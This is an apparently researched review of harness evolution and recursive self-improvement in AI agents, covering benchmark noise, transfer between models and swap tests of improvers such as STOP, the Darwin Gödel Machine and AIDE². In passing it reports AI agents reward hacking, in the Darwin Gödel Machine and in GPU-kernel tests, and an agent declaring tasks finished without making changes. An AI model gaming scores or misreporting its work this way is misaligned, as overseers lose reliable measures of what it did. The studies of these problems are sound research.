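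Lee and colleagues wrote the proposer's own instructions by hand, as a skill. They found that improving the skill's wording affected the search more than changing the number of rounds or candidates. They advise running several short searches just to correct the skill before starting a full one.

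## Do evolved harnesses work on new tasks and other models?

An evolved harness is worth having only if its gain holds up outside the search, and chance alone can produce something that looks like a gain. Suppose an agent passes each of 100 tasks with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The standard error of its score on one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. If a search tests this agent ten times without changing the harness at all, the best of the ten scores averages about 77%. A chart of the best score so far would seem to show the harness improving by seven points.

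Scores on real benchmarks usually vary less than this, because an agent passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) reports four runs of one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The results imply that the agent passed 60 of the 89 tasks in every run, 20 in only some runs, and 9 in none. If only those 20 tasks vary, the standard error of one run is about 2.5 points, which is still more than the 1.7 points by which the harness from Meta-Harness beat Terminus-KIRA.

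*HarnessBank* (2026) shows how this can mislead a search. Its developers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying agents, on programming problems. From 15 generations, the system picked the agent with the highest score, which had solved 11 of 15 tasks (73.3%) with one attempt at each. When the developers tested the same agent again, it solved 8 (53.3%).

### How to separate progress from luck

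Repeated runs are the most direct remedy, since averaging four runs halves the standard error, but they are expensive. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a single pass over Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $180. Repeated runs also can't show whether an edit helps only on the tasks used in the search. Researchers need held-out tasks to detect that.

A fixed acceptance rule prevents anyone from deciding after the fact what counts as a gain. HarnessBank counts a new harness as a gain only if it beats the old one by more than two standard errors in a task-by-task comparison. A useless edit meets this rule by chance about 2% of the time, so a search that tries 30 useless edits has roughly an even chance of accepting at least one. HarnessBank therefore applies the rule again on sealed tests. In its developers' comparison, HarnessBank met the rule on four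 of five sealed tests, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one and GEPA on none.

Even a real gain may not justify the search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared harness evolution with test-time scaling, which uses the same budget for more attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, evolution did no better than test-time scaling, and its harnesses generalised little to held-out tasks. But it improved on the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games with no instructions, and by 11% on another set of games.

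### Gains on new tasks

Ursekar and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, asked coding agents to improve other agents on five benchmarks. The agents under improvement all ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Each search could evaluate eight versions, and the team repeated every search three times, for 105 runs in total. (The later conference version of the paper adds 15 runs of GEPA.) The best results on average came from Scale's own coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5:

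| Benchmark | Starting agent | Average after three searches |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (practical research tasks) | 7% | 26% |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | 38% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 61% | 73% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60% | 64% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 87% | 86% |

The gains came on tasks that need tools, such as a search engine, which a harness can supply. The starting agent for GAIA had no tools, so it had a lot of room to improve. GAIA also had no test set separate from its training and validation tasks, so its figure may partly reflect luck in which harness was selected. The searches for better harnesses found little that improved the model's reasoning. On the science and mathematics questions, raising the budget to 32 evaluations made no difference.

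After their first round of changes, the coding agents edited prompts more than half the time, but other edits were more productive. When Ursekar and colleagues allowed changes only to prompts, tool descriptions and parameters, the average score over the five benchmarks rose from 50% to 54%. GEPA, limited to the same kinds of edits, also reached 54%. When the agents could change the whole program, the average reached 61%.

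A harness change that improves results on one benchmark can worsen them on another. In one search on GAIA, the optimiser added a tool that checks answers in several steps. Accuracy rose by 5.75 points on GAIA but fell by 17.8 points on SimpleQA, where the extra steps made simple questions harder to answer.

Two other studies found the same problem in harnesses from well-known methods. *TransHarness* (2026) used several methods to evolve the same starting harness from records of runs on other tasks, then tested the results on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. The starting harness scored 73.2%. The Meta-Harness version gained 12.7 points on tasks the starting harness had failed but lost 16.8 on tasks it had solved, for a net loss of 4.1. The Self-Harness version gained 13.3 points and lost 13.0, for a net gain of 0.3.

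*Harmony Harness* (2026) moved harnesses between two benchmarks of secure programming, BaxBench and SecRepoBench. Meta-Harness fell below the baseline in both directions, from 42.9% to 39.3% and from 46.7% to 36.7%. These drops are consistent with losing one task out of 28 and three out of 30, so this is weak evidence by itself. Harmony Harness separates general changes from those meant for one benchmark and loads only the general ones on other benchmarks. It gained 14.2 and 23.3 points in the same two tests, although these are its developers' own results.

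*RRSI* (2026), short for regularised recursive self-improvement, tries to prevent overfitting during the search. According to Shah and Nehal Kathrotia at Google, it allows smaller and smaller edits as the search goes on, and a language model rejects rules that fit only particular tasks. Unrestricted evolution scored highest on the tasks used for development, but it gained almost nothing on other benchmarks and more than doubled the tokens used per task. RRSI's harnesses did better than those from unrestricted evolution on held-out tasks and other benchmarks, in coding, office work and engineering design, and cost less to run.

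Sometimes the search finds a good harness but fails to return it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a controlled study on ARC-AGI-3, found that scores on development tasks could rise while scores on held-out tasks fell. Choosing among the saved versions with a simple rule based on development scores recovered part of the loss. The researchers specified this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

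### Nine models as harness engineers

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine models can improve a harness. Each model started with the same minimal harness, which had a shell and a way to submit an answer. The model could test its changes on 160 validation tasks, up to 20 times over 48 hours. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the tasks in every case. The final score came from 448 other tasks in web search, office work and general agent work.

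| Harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of 16.6 points was the largest, and about four fifths of it came from search tasks. The starting harness had no dedicated tools for searching or reading web pages, so GPT-5.6 Sol built them. Its 3.1-point lead over the human-built harness on general tasks is weak evidence of a better harness, because it amounts to two tasks out of 64 and Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

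The choice of tasks also favours large gains. Huang and colleagues tested 12 earlier harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and kept those on which better harnesses tended to score higher. This makes Evo-Bench useful for comparing harness engineers, but the 16.6-point gain can't be used to predict the gain on an ordinary mix of work.

Most models found their best harness early and then made it worse or stopped. Only two used all 20 rounds. Ursekar and colleagues had also found that the best version on tool-use tasks usually appeared in the first half of a search. Still, when Huang and colleagues doubled the budget in Evo-Bench from 24 to 48 hours, the final scores of both models they tested rose.

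### Moving a finished harness to another model

Huang and colleagues replaced the model that does the tasks and ran the whole search for a harness again. The overall score rose for all three models they tried, which shows that the search works with different models. They describe the evolved harnesses as highly transferable, but they never moved a finished harness from one model to another in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a harness made for one model helps another. One of the searches raised GLM-5.2's overall score but cut its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

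Other studies froze the harness before changing the model:

| Study | Harness evolved with | Then used with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ursekar and colleagues, customer service | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | +24 |
| Ursekar and colleagues, customer service | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +22 |
| Ursekar and colleagues, GAIA | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-4B | +8 |
| Ursekar and colleagues, GAIA | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −6 |
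| Ursekar and colleagues, GPQA | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the changes in the searches behind all five rows. The customer-service harness had also gained the most with its original model, 34 points. For harnesses that had gained little with their original model, the changes in score on other models were scattered around zero, as one would expect if part of the original gain had been luck.

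*HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved a harness for GPT-5.4 on reported bugs in Python projects, then gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's average score rose by 3.8 points, but the results varied by project. Claude gained 18.1 points on the astronomy library astropy and lost 10.5 on the testing tool pytest, where it had already scored 84.2% with the starting harness. *HarnessCompass* attributes this to some changes made for GPT-5.4 that were unnecessary for Claude.

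The largest gains come from *TTHE* (2026), which evolves a harness for each small batch of tasks. On questions that an agent answers by querying a database, a harness evolved with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5's score from 36% to 68% and MiMo V2.5's from 32% to 56%. Both models answered the same batches of questions used to evolve the harness, so the result is good evidence that a harness can suit several models but doesn't show whether it works on new questions.

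Separating these tests resolves much of the disagreement about transfer. The content of the harness probably explains a good part of the rest. Adding a missing tool helps nearly any model that can use it, whereas a correction for one model's recurring mistakes may only slow down a model that doesn't make them. Shah and Kathrotia describe models that started from the same harness and wrote different repairs. One added a way out of repetitive loops, another a review of its hasty edits, and a third made settings persist between commands. In their survey of such systems, code for checking work and managing memory transferred much better than the wording of prompts.

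### Writing an update and benefiting from it

The model that receives a harness also matters. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, a different team from the one behind Agentic Harness Engineering, varied the model that writes the updates and the model that does the tasks separately. For a task model $f$ and an updating model $e$, the gain is

$$\Delta(f,e) = J(f, H_{f,e}) - J(f, H_0)$$

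where $J$ is the pass rate, $H_0$ is the starting harness and $H_{f,e}$ is the harness after $e$ has updated it. A model's ability to write updates is its average gain across three task models. Its ability to benefit is its largest gain across three updating models.

The seven models hardly differed in how useful their updates were, with the best and worst at most 3.1 points apart on any of three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, updates from Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, raised scores by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for updates from Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the two models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill enabled Opus to solve a task it had previously failed.

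The benefit varied much more:

| Model doing the tasks | SWE-bench Verified before | Gain there | Gain on MCP-Atlas (tool use) | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

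Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-range models benefit most and weak models little. The pattern is clear on SWE-bench Verified but much less clear on SkillsBench, where the weakest model gained as much as the strongest. Each figure is the largest of three gains, which inflates it a little.

The weak models' problem was partly that they made poor use of what they received. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in 25% of its runs, while Opus did in 96%. When Qwen3-32B opened one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. Qwen3-32B also drifted further from the instructions as a task went on.

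Lin and colleagues therefore advise spending money on the model that does the tasks, not on the one that writes the updates. Evo-Bench is a reason for caution, because the choice of updating model made a difference of more than ten points there. The most likely explanation is that the updates were of different kinds. Lin and colleagues' models wrote skills, prompts and memories, which a small model can do adequately, while the models in Evo-Bench had to build tools and control code from almost nothing.

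### Google's comparison of small edits and free rewriting

Shah and Kathrotia tested whether limits on editing make a harness more portable. They used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The search used 12 tasks for development and 8 for validation, all from the mathematics library sympy. The held-out test used 20 more sympy tasks and 20 from django, a web framework that was not used in the search.

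The starting harness was 142 lines of Python in four modules, with a limit of 12 turns per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the tasks, and a stronger Gemini model proposed the edits. In the modular method, the stronger model changed one module at a time, and the search kept an edit only if it passed validation, its new lines ran, and the agent used fewer than 110,000 tokens per task. In free rewriting, the stronger model changed all four modules at once, with no validation and no token limit.

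| Harness | Solved by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved by Gemini 4 Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 114,800 | 4 of 40 (10.0%) | 140,400 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 237,600 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Written rules only | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 143,900 |
| Free rewriting | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 284,700 |
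| One module at a time | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 46,700 | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 64,800 |

With the starting harness, Flash spent most runs rereading long files until it ran out of turns. In others, it declared the work finished without changing anything. The first accepted edit shortened old file contents in the conversation and showed the agent how many turns it had left. The second showed files in small sections and rejected empty answers. An edit that raised the limit to 18 turns did well on the development tasks but worse on validation, so the search rejected it. The last accepted edit stopped the agent from finishing until its code compiled and a test passed.

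Written rules did not work as a substitute for this code. The first rule was that the model should not finish with an empty or untested change, yet on the django tasks the share of runs that ended without a check rose from 15% to 30%.

Each task is worth 2.5 points, so free rewriting's higher score with Flash reflects a single task. The rise from 2 tasks to 16 is far too large to be chance. The nearly tenfold difference in running cost is also clear, and comes largely from free rewriting raising the limit to 28 turns without shortening recent file contents. On Argon, the modular harness led by three tasks, which could easily be luck.

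Modular editing used 100 trial runs in its search, compared with 24 for free rewriting. It also had validation and a token limit, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of editing one module at a time. Both evolved harnesses far outperformed the starting harness on Argon, which shows that a harness evolved with one model can help a stronger one, at least within the Gemini family.

### Will stronger models make these gains redundant?

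If models learn to do what a harness now makes them do, much of this work may be temporary. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), Lilian Weng, formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that models may absorb many harness improvements. But she argues that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear" (quoted in NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement*). In her post announcing the essay, she said it was hard to forecast how much future self-improvement will rely on harnesses.

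The best evidence that models absorb what harnesses provide is that strong models gained little on SWE-bench Verified in Lin and colleagues' study, and that Claude did worse where a harness corrected faults that Claude didn't have. Developers can speed up this absorption by training a model on the behaviour that a good harness produces. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) predicts that sufficiently capable models will also no longer need people to design the stages of the search for a harness.

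Strong models still gain from an evolved harness when the original lacks something they need. GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled on the database questions. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that an evolved harness raised the score of Kimi K3, a leading open model, by 0.049 on 72 held-out planning tasks and cut the average number of steps from 23.3 to 10.1. The score gain is small and has no noise estimate, but the reduction in steps is useful in itself.

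In Google's experiment, Gemini 4 Argon never submitted an empty answer with the starting harness, so it didn't need the code that blocked empty answers for Flash. But Argon still used up its turns reading long files and solved 4 of 40 tasks, while the weaker Flash solved 16 with the better harness. Even a stronger model can't shorten its conversation history if the harness gives it no way to do so.

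Harnesses also contain some information that a model could not work out however intelligent it was. For example, GLM-5's rule about leaving some answers empty on AppWorld reflects a convention of the benchmark, which a model has to learn.

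## Can the system that makes the improvements improve itself?

The harness searches produced agents that were better at their tasks. Recursive self-improvement also requires agents to get better at improving agents, which does not necessarily follow from getting better at tasks.

### What counts as recursive

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, 2017), provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good was describing feedback in technological development.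 That feedback could involve many agents, both people and computers, and does not require a single program that rewrites itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a narrower definition in his work on "seed AI" in the 2000s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he counted self-improvement as recursive only if it increases the system's ability to improve itself, not just its performance on tasks.

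In September 2026, Yi Duan and colleagues proposed a five-level scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarises the scale as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. People lead development at the lower levels, while systems at the higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that this is a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people.

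Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, put the claim in a form that an experiment can test. Let $g(s, I)$ be the average gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a fixed budget. A later improver $I'$ is better than $I$ at that starting point only if

$$g(s, I') > g(s, I)$$

for the same $s$. To check this, researchers can run a swap test: they give both improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the systems that result.

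A single run usually can't show whether the improver has got better, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Suppose an early improver adds 0.1 to the score of system A, and a later one adds 0.8 to the score of system B. The second gain may be larger only because system B had a fault that any improver would have found.

### An improver that takes itself as input

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built one of the first language-model systems of this kind, described in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). An improver here is a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. STOP starts with a simple improver written by people and then applies it to its own code:

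$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $L$ is the language model, and $I_{t-1}$ appears twice because it is both the program doing the work and the program to improve. The score $\hat{u}$ measures how much a candidate improver raises the results of programs for other tasks. The developers chose this score because they assumed that an improver that is good at improving other programs will probably also be good at improving improvers.

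STOP includes a proper swap test, because its developers ran the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks with the same initial solutions. Chen and colleagues class the result as mixed. The self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 as the language model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A loop like this therefore seems to need a fairly capable model to start with, and it doesn't make the model more capable, since $L$ stays the same in every round.

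### Coding agents that edit their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are generally impractical. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a system by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, tests changes instead of proving that they will help.

The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks one agent, has that agent modify a copy of its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Working agents stay in the archive even if their scores are mediocre, so the system can return later to a version that at first looked unpromising. *Beyond Superintelligence*, an article on the trade site Techstrong.ai, reports that the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

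In the developers' tests, the full system did better than two restricted versions. One had self-modification switched off, so the starting agent made every change. The other had no archive and always built on the latest agent.

The version without self-modification is the most relevant to recursion. Chen and colleagues explain that it shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It does not show that a late improver would beat an early one on the same agent, because the two runs soon contain different agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did some reward hacking, raising a score without fixing the fault that the score was meant to detect.

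The system assumes that editing an agent is a programming task, so a better programmer should be a better improver. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, drops this assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the machine's measure, clade-level metaproductivity, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. In biology, a clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks and its descendants average 55%, while agent B solves 50% and its descendants average 65%. A search guided by the agents' own scores would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

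The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer to what recursion requires, since it rewards agents for how well their descendants perform. But the descendants' scores still come from the benchmark used in the search. The developers of a rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, compared the harnesses the two systems had evolved on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark outside the search. The Huxley harness lost 3.4 points, while the Mendel harness gained 10.0. On the tasks used to evolve it, the Mendel harness had risen from 50.8% to 93.2%.

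### Making the procedure for changes editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it maintained its archive or chose parents. It also relied on agents getting better at modifying their own code as they got better at programming, and improvement in other skills does not have the same effect. For example, getting better at grading essays does not make an agent better at editing code.

Hyperagents, a 2026 system from a team that again included Jenny Zhang, lets the agent edit its own procedure for making changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains across several domains. Its developers also moved an evolved improver to new tasks to see whether its ability carried over. However, they moved the evolved task agent along with it, so a better starting agent could explain the gain as easily as a better improver. Chen and colleagues therefore do not count this as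 a swap test.

Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, propose a similar step for harness search. Their inner loop has a worker that attempts a task, an evaluator that diagnoses the failures, and an evolution agent that edits the worker's harness. The worker, its starting harness, the evaluator and the evolution agent together form a blueprint $\Lambda$. An outer loop edits the blueprint and looks for

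$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\Lambda} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(t_i, \Lambda, K)$$

where $B$ is the best score that the inner loop reaches on task $t_i$ in $K$ rounds. This is meta-learning again, with a harness in place of a network's weights. It is expensive, because testing one blueprint on 10 tasks for 20 rounds takes 200 runs of the worker. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear whether the outer loop would find a better blueprint than engineers can write.

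### AIDE²: a research agent as the thing to improve

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough experiments so far. The researchers work at Weco AI, which builds agents for machine-learning research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a public score, such as a model's accuracy on visible data. It keeps editing the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers both the language model and the cost of running its programs. It then submits one solution. The system scores that solution on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average over $T$ tasks:

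$$g(a) = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_T}{T}$$

where $p_t$ is the private score of the solution that agent $a$ submits for task $t$. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and the design of harnesses.

In the outer loop, another research agent reads the earlier agents' code and grades, then rewrites the best agent. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. Because every agent has the same budget, a higher grade means the agent uses its budget better. The private data filtered out many false improvements. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public scores.

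The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals, of which the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four changes.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress. Chen and colleagues calculate how many a search would accept if no proposal were better than the starting agent and scores differed only by chance. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. For a starting agent and 99 proposals, the expected number is

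$$\sum_{i=2}^{100} \frac{1}{i} \approx 4.2$$

Three such runs would accept about 13 changes, and the three AIDE² runs also accepted 13. The comparison is rough because some AIDE² proposals crashed and others were clearly worse than the agent they replaced, so luck alone would probably have produced fewer than 13.

### Results outside the search

Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The table gives scores for the starting agent, the best agent after 47 steps, the final agent and Weco's hand-built agent. Higher is better.

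| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Final agent | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

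The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent, but its lead over the hand-built agent is less consistent. That lead is far larger than the margin of error on ALE-Bench, only about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and negligible on FML-Bench. It is also large on WeatherBench 2, the one field absent from the search, but that test was a single task with three runs per agent.

Much of the gain came from fixing weaknesses in the starting agent, which put the full history of its attempts into most prompts and always built on its best solution so far. The final agent reads a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. It also switches between five general strategies and regularly reworks its best solution using a different one. One new rule for choosing the final answer never changed the choice.

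Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, on a kind of task that the search had not used. The agents wrote faster GPU kernels and were scored on each kernel's speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training runs, and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed there or lost more than half of its measured speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the hand-built agent.

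With 38 cases, that is a fall from 21 to 12, and the final agent beats the hand-built one by three cases. The measure also cannot distinguish an agent that exploits the test from one whose kernel happens to work badly in a larger program. Still, a search that rewards only high grades could easily have made this problem worse, and there is no sign that it did.

### The decisive test

So far, these results concern how good the agents are as researchers. In the main run, the hand-built agent made every proposal for rewriting the discovered agents, which did no rewriting themselves.

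Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. It consisted of six runs of 50 steps, all starting from the step-47 agent. The improver was the step-47 agent itself in three runs and the hand-built agent in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the hand-built one. Runs with the step-47 agent as improver approached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the others, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much.

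This leaves the main claim of recursion unproven. The test was also hard to pass, because both improvers began with an agent so strong that it left limited room for improvement. The starting agent was not tested as an improver, so the test can't show whether the accepted changes had made AIDE² better at improving agents than it was at the start.

The comparison depends heavily on the strength of the hand-built agent, which came from the same company. Srikanth and colleagues defend it as a strong baseline because it beat six other research agents on FML-Bench. But its leads over the best of them were small, and that test left out the agent that the benchmark's developers had introduced. On ALE-Bench, the hand-built agent did no better than the pared-down starting agent, so AIDE²'s success there may partly reflect a weak baseline.

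### An agent as its own optimiser

In another September 2026 study, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Qiankai Xu has one model both do the tasks and edit the harness it runs in, instead of using a separate improver. Each round, the model attempts 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. It then opens a new session in the same harness, reads the complete records and can change any of the code. Each edit therefore also changes the harness in which the model makes its next edit.

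The starting harness was 49 lines long. The limit on new lines fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. The new version had to run without errors, but nobody checked whether it scored higher than the old one.

| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Commercial harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
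| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

These are averages on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks. The commercial harness was Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models. The two stronger models matched the commercial harness, which is impressive for five rounds with no human engineering. On five other benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained 12.5 points on average, but nearly all of this came from one benchmark where the starting harness kept failing because command outputs were too long. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

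GPT-5.6 Luna shows how this kind of feedback can go wrong. In the first round, it added code that deletes old messages when a conversation gets too long. The deleted messages contained information it needed, so its runs took longer. Luna attributed this to useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. Eventually it was deleting users' requests before it had dealt with them. Testing each new version against the old one would probably have caught this.

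Xu did not test whether the later harnesses made a model better at editing harnesses. That would have required letting the first and fifth versions edit the same harness and comparing the results.

### How often researchers run the swap test

Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in papers that use the term "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 90 studies that apply the term to their own system, and 26 of these claim to have produced a better improver. Some related comparison is reported in 23 of the 26, and the new system did better in 22 of those comparisons. Only four studies ran an early and a late improver from identical starting points with the same budget.

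STOP is one of the four, and the other three report that their improver got better. In MetaRSI (2026), Zihan Tan and colleagues had the original and updated improvers each work on a copy of the same system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Sivia also showed a benefit from the updated improver when both versions revised the same skill. The evidence from MASS is weaker because one model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and two benchmarks with automatic tests showed no gain.

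Improvers can therefore improve, at least in a few narrow settings. That is still far from Good's intelligence explosion, which would require each new improver to make the next one better. A single swap test can't show this because it compares only two improvers. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

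### The parts that stayed fixed

In STOP, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, Hyperagents, AIDE² and Xu's study, only the code and text around the base model could improve, and the model's weights never changed. People chose the evaluator, the pool of tasks and the budget, and the systems had to work within them.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That is stricter than Yudkowsky's standard, which requires only a greater capacity to improve, but these experiments do leave out what Bentley requires. A better harness lets a model use more of its ability, and the gains will presumably shrink as less unused ability remains.

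Researchers also have a good reason to keep some parts fixed. If the budget grew during a run, a higher score could result from the larger budget alone. If the evaluator changed, scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), by Alex Iacob and colleagues, changes its evaluators and checks each replacement against a fixed reference. One of its agents writes mathematical proofs, which a panel of graders scores. The panel included a grader that had evolved alongside the agent. The agent beat a version designed by people when that grader's scores were counted, but without them the two roughly tied, with the agent at 4.03 and the human-designed version at 4.08.

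## Can agents run the experiments that train a model?

AIDE² and similar systems left model weights unchanged. Changing them requires training experiments, in which someone writes the training code, chooses the data, runs the training and uses the result to decide what to try next. Researchers have tested agents on this work since at least 2023, and the 2026 tests mostly use small models that train in minutes or hours.

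### Experiments that last five minutes

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in 2026 as a minimal program for letting an agent run training experiments unattended. It has three main files. One prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. Another is the training script, which contains the model's architecture, its optimiser and its settings. The third is a page of instructions for the agent, which a person writes and revises. One experiment goes as follows:

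1. The agent reads the script and the earlier results and decides on a change, such as a deeper network or a lower learning rate.
2. It edits the script and runs it. Training stops after five minutes.
3. The fixed measuring code calculates the new model's loss on validation text.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the new script and builds on it. Otherwise it returns to the old one.

The loss is measured in bits per byte. An uncompressed byte is eight bits, so a model that scores 0.98 predicts the text well enough to compress it to about an eighth of its original size.

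*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, singles out the time limit as the clever part because it makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each sentence, but it gets through fewer sentences in five minutes. The limit also means that the winning script is the best for five minutes of training on that particular GPU, and a different script might win in a longer run.

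### Agents against older search methods

Karpathy's agent lowered the loss of a model with about 50 million parameters to roughly 0.978 in fewer than 100 experiments. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether older methods could do the same job. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script automatically and set the permitted ranges by hand. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated every search three times with different random seeds.

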